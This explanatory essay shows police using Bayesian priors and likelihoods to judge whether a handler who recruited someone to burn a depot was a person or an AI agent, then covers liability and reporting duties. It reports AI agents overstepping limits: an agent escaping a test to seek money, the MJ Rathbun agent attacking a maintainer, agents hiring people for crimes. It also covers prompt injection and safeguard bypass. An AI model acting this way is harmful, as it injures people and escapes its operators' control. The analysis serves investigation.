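Every number in this example is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often handlers use models or what traces each kind of handler leaves.

Before examining the chat, police put the starting probabilities, or priors, at 70% for a human handler, 27% for a machine-assisted handler, 2.9% for a delegated agent and 0.1% for an unsanctioned agent. The two explanations in which a person runs the chat get 97% because the handlers investigators have traced were people, and anyone can use a translation program. The 3% for an agent of either kind is lower than the 10% in the wallet example, and no data show which is closer to the truth.

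The unsanctioned agent seems so unlikely partly because it would have needed money to make the depot handler's three payments. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a Claude agent that reached the internet during a test and tried to find money for a phone number. It failed and used a free email service instead.

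Suppose police then find three things. A detector they have tested on similar chats flags the handler's messages as machine text. Phones from other arrests show the same account answering many recruits instantly at all hours. Finally, an AI company's records contain the handler's side of the chat but no order from a person to set the fire.

For each explanation, police multiply its current probability by the probability of the finding if that explanation is true. For the machine-like text, that gives:

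- human handler: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- machine-assisted handler: 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216
- delegated agent: 0.029 × 0.9 = 0.0261
- unsanctioned agent: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

The four products add up to 0.278. Dividing each by that total makes them add up to 100% again, so the probability of a human handler is now 0.035/0.278, or 12.6%. Police repeat the calculation for each later finding, starting from the new probabilities.

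| | Human handler | Machine-assisted handler | Delegated agent | Unsanctioned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 70% | 27% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Probability of machine-like text | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Result | 12.6% | 77.7% | 9.4% | 0.3% |
| Probability of instant replies to many recruits at all hours | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Result | 5.6% | 34.3% | 58.1% | 2.0% |
| Probability of records with no human order for the fire | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
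| Result | 0.1% | 4.3% | 73.0% | 22.6% |

A human handler who uses no model leaves no records with an AI company, so the 0.001 represents the chance that police have matched the chat to the wrong account. A machine-assisted handler's records should show him asking the model to translate or draft the order. A delegated agent's records could lack the order because the person gave it somewhere else, and the 0.1 is a guess at how often that happens.

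The text mainly helps distinguish a person writing alone from the other kinds of handler. It is 16 times as probable with a machine-assisted handler as with a person writing alone, and only slightly more probable still with an agent. The timing helps distinguish agents from people, because it is 14 times as probable with either kind of agent as with either kind of person.

Neither the text nor the timing helps distinguish a delegated agent from an unsanctioned one. The delegated agent was 29 times as probable before police opened the chat, and it still is after both findings. The two differ only in an instruction that the recruit never saw, so only evidence from the handler's side can help much. The records cut the ratio from 29 to about 3. The timing of the account holder's deposits can help a little.

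### Findings that overlap

The multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent under each explanation. For example, if police already knew the handler was a person using a model, learning about the text should not change how likely they think the instant replies are.

That may well be false, because some people who use a model have software that drafts replies inside the messaging app, which produces both machine-like text and fast answers. Suppose that, among machine-assisted handlers whose text a detector flags, 30% reply instantly to many recruits, rather than 5%. After the first two findings, the probability would then be 76% for the machine-assisted handler and 21% for the delegated agent, compared with 34% and 58% in the table. Once the records are included, the delegated agent would still be the most likely, at 60%.

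Counting one finding twice causes a larger error. If police run a second detector that always agrees with the first and treat its flag as new evidence, their estimated probability of a human handler falls from 12.6% to 0.9%, even though the second flag adds no information.

Police can check how much an overlap between findings matters by redoing the calculation without one of them. The company's log already shows that a model wrote the messages, so the detector's flag is arguably redundant once police have matched the log to the phone. Leaving out the flag changes none of the four final figures by much more than one percentage point. If arguing over the detector's reliability would take up two days of a trial, the prosecution could drop the flag.

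### A real case with odds attached

Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer, has publicly made an estimate of this kind. In February 2026 he rejected code that an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had offered to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent's account then published a 1,100-word attack on him. The case involved no recruit, but Shambaugh, like the depot police, had to ask whether a person had written the attack, ordered it, or done neither.

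He first looked at the timing. The account had worked day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. In a post on his website, The Shamblog, he took this as good evidence that an agent was acting by itself, but added that it was still unclear whether its operator had directed the attack.

The operator then came forward anonymously, described the set-up and shared the file of standing instructions that shaped the agent's personality. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives Shambaugh's odds after this disclosure: 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote or prompted it while pretending to be an agent. One clue was that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes while the agent's posts had straight ones, which suggests that the operator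 wrote the statement separately, in a word processor.

His 75% is far above the 22.6% for the depot, mostly because his starting estimate was higher. The account had openly identified itself as an agent before the dispute, and an agent is more likely to be behind harsh words than a fire. But his evidence on the decisive point was weaker than a company's records. It was a statement from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their own part, and he acknowledged that all of it might be made up.

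### Four errors of judgement

A person can pose as an AI. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, became world news when accounts there discussed their own consciousness and declared hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced six such themes to the accounts that started them. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged another, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human account holders behind 1.5 million claimed agents.

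Li's test relies on the agents' software waking them on a regular schedule, usually every four hours or more. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of four, four, five and three hours give a score of about 0.2. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classed as human-influenced. Shambaugh cites this as 54% of the site's activity coming from "humans masquerading as bots". That overstates the finding, because an irregular account may belong to a real agent whose owner sometimes prompts it.

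The test would be no use on the depot chat, where the handler writes when the recruit does. If the handler told the recruit that it was an AI, that claim should be treated with caution, because a human recruiter might make it so that police stop looking for him. If 1% of human handlers and 5% of AI agents would make the claim, it would raise a 3% chance that the handler is an agent to only about 13%.

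A recruit can also blame a machine falsely, perhaps expecting sympathy, but experiments suggest that he would get little. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American volunteers a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts, and asked them to rate blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user had only told the AI to make money, the user scored 49.7 and the AI 73.7. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking, participants consistently judged the person to be more of a cause than the AI.

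These were small online samples, with about 50 people in each version of the first comparison, and judges may respond differently from volunteers reading a story. Still, the account holder seems to have more to gain from blaming the AI than the recruit does. Police should be at least as wary of an account holder who says his AI agent thought of the fire as of a recruit who says an AI sent him.

An investigator who never considers an AI agent has in effect given it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise, because zero times anything is zero. If police in the example consider only the two explanations with a person at the keyboard, the same three findings leave them 98% sure of a machine-assisted handler. They would then spend months looking for someone who was typing. One warning sign of this mistake is that the combination of findings is less than a twentieth as probable with only those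 two explanations as with all four. When every explanation on the list makes the evidence very improbable, the list is probably too short.

The last error, and the hardest to avoid, is to treat a missing human order as proof that nobody gave one. An order can be in several places outside the log of the conversation:

- **The agent's configuration.** According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook, people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, its posting rules and what it retains between sessions. One sentence in such a file can direct a month of messages.
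- **Another company's records.** MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no company had the whole picture.
- **A stranger's text.** Someone can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* lists this as a way to make an agent hire people for a crime, although the researchers found no example. The order would then come from a person who neither owns the agent nor pays for it.
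- **A deleted agent.** Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case in which federal agents ask about illegal network access, three months after the small agents that arranged it have ceased to exist.

An order that police find may not have been written by a human. The standard version of the instruction file used by the AI agent MJ Rathbun invites the agent to rewrite it. The operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared, or whether a person had added it. The operator's messages did not help settle this, since most were as short as "respond how you want". Police therefore need earlier versions of such a file as well as the latest one.

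The result in this example depends most on how thoroughly police search. The table uses an assumed figure of one in ten for the share of delegated agents whose records would contain no order. If police read only the conversation log, that figure might be one in two, and the probability of an unsanctioned agent would be 6%. If they also read the configuration, its history and the records of every other company involved, the figure might be one in a hundred, and the probability would be 66%. A report to the prosecutor should therefore list where police looked and state that they found no order there.

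### Who has committed a crime

Under the law of England and Wales, the recruit's guilt depends mostly on what he knew, and very little on whether a person or an AI was behind the username. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains the doctrine of innocent agency. A person who carries out part of a crime without knowing the facts that make it criminal is an innocent agent, and the law treats whoever used him as the one who committed it. In Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife was not because she did not know about the poison.

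Krook's modern example is a terrorist attack that an agent has split into errands. One person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, a third rents storage space, a fourth finds out where a big sporting event will take place and a fifth buys tickets. Each errand is legal, and nobody running one can see the plan. If a human had planned the attack, he would bear the guilt. Nobody can prosecute an AI agent, so the guilt has to fall on its user. In Krook's example, the user bypassed the agent's safeguards in order to attack the event. If nobody had done that, there might be nobody to convict.

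The depot recruit could plausibly have been an innocent agent when he took the photographs, but hardly when he lit the fire, unless the handler had convinced him that, for example, the owner had agreed to it for a film. Not asking may not protect him, since Krook notes that a tasker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask can count as having known. His own messages are the best evidence of what he believed, and they are on his phone whether the handler was a human or an AI.

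Krook applies the law to five scenarios and four parties, which gives his twenty combinations:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues a lawful goal by unlawful means | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User deliberately prompts a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
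| Several users instruct one agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents recruit other agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

The table matches his totals of one clear liability, ten conditional and nine with none only if you count the two entries marked "unlikely" as conditional and "very unlikely" as no liability.

The count of nine "no" entries out of twenty makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine are for the AI agent itself, which no court could convict in any scenario. The unknown user gets a "no" because police can't find him, although he is as guilty as any other user if he ordered the crime. Provider records might supply the missing evidence. The recruit's entry is never "no", and one guilty person is enough for a conviction. The scenarios are also not equally common, so the count does not mean that 45%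 of such crimes would go unpunished.

Two points of English law also need correcting. Krook relies on a 1980s ruling to suggest that a user can be guilty of a more serious crime than the one he ordered if he foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence that a person intended to help. A user who ordered photographs and thought a fire was possible is therefore harder to convict of arson than Krook implies. Krook also says that helpers usually go free if the main crime never happens. But the Serious Crime Act 2007 made it an offence to encourage or assist a crime whether or not anyone commits it. A person who told an agent to offer money for a fire could be guilty even if every recruit refused.

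The case against the account holder is hardest to judge when the agent was unsanctioned. Krook's table lists "no" for him because he intended no crime. But a person can also commit arson recklessly, by knowing of a risk and unreasonably taking it. If the depot agent's owner read its proposal for a fire on Monday and left the agent running until Thursday, a prosecutor might argue that he was reckless. The court would first have to accept that he caused the fire, since another adult knowingly chose to light it.

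Civil courts have more latitude, and Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that they use the interaction log to find the point at which an agent went beyond the job it had been given. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the Davos forum, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the approach to the organisers but not the payment. In the depot job, a court could likewise treat the photographs as within the instructions and the fire as outside them. Yao also points to California's AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. That law concerns compensation and would not make the account holder guilty of arson.

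The model's developer is the least likely of the three to face a criminal charge. It can point to its safeguards, and English criminal law seldom punishes a failure to act. Evidence that the company had seen the same behaviour in its own tests, or had flagged this account and done nothing, would weaken that defence. Krook proposes making developers strictly liable for systemic harm, so that no proof of fault would be needed. He also proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, though he admits that this could criminalise researchers who test them.

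### Whom to notify

The depot police should tell the prosecutor as soon as they seriously suspect an AI agent, because preservation requests to the companies can't wait for the analysis. The defence will also need to know, because the suspicion could affect the recruit's sentence even if it doesn't clear him, and his lawyer may want an expert to examine the same logs.

If the model seems to run at an American company, the police can ask the FBI to contact the company. They can send the request through a unit like the Transatlantic Operations Department of Hungary's National Bureau of Investigation, which received the FBI's warning in the Győr case, according to 444.hu's *Az FBI szólt a magyar rendőrségnek* (2026).

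The reporting duties in force in 2026 fall on AI companies. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January and requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an empty depot burning down would probably not qualify. Members of the public can also report incidents under the law, so a foreign police force could use that route.

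The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting than California's law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and serious harm to property counts. A burned depot could therefore qualify in Europe but not in California. Both duties depend on the company knowing about the incident. If an agent hired the recruit and nobody at the company noticed, a letter from the police may be how the company learns that it has an incident to report.

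IST found that the companies and the institute involved in the summer's incidents disclosed different amounts of detail, and it asks what a standard form should contain. In a recruitment case, police could make the company's search much easier by sending the handler's permanent account number, a few distinctive messages with their exact times, and the payment identifiers. They should also ask the company to preserve the agent's instructions and configuration. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. An authority can issue such an order before deciding whether to investigate.

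### What several linked arrests would add

If police find four recruits who dealt with the same account, the timing evidence improves a great deal. But the three extra phones don't help show whether somebody ordered the fires, and an AI agent that was delegated the task is still 29 times as probable as one acting without authorization.

The targets may help show whether an AI was behind the tasking. If all four recruits attacked sites connected with Ukraine, somebody probably wanted those sites attacked. If one burned a bus depot, another photographed a dental clinic and a third removed a sign from a car park, no single motive fits, and police should ask whether the jobs were steps in unrelated tasks.

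A log from a separate account could strengthen the evidence. Suppose police recover one from an account holder with no connection to the first, and it shows the same model arranging a fire, again without a human order. If the two cases have a common cause, police can multiply by the records' probabilities a second time, which raises the probability of an unsanctioned agent from 22.6% to about 74%. If both logs lack an order only because the same company failed to hand over the configuration files, the probability stays at 22.6%.

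One confirmed case would also change the prior for the next. If police raised the prior for an unsanctioned agent from 0.1% to 1%, and lowered the prior for a human handler by the same amount, the same three findings would put the probability of an unsanctioned agent at about 75%. Police could then compare the chats from the confirmed case with those on phones they had kept from old arrests that led nowhere.
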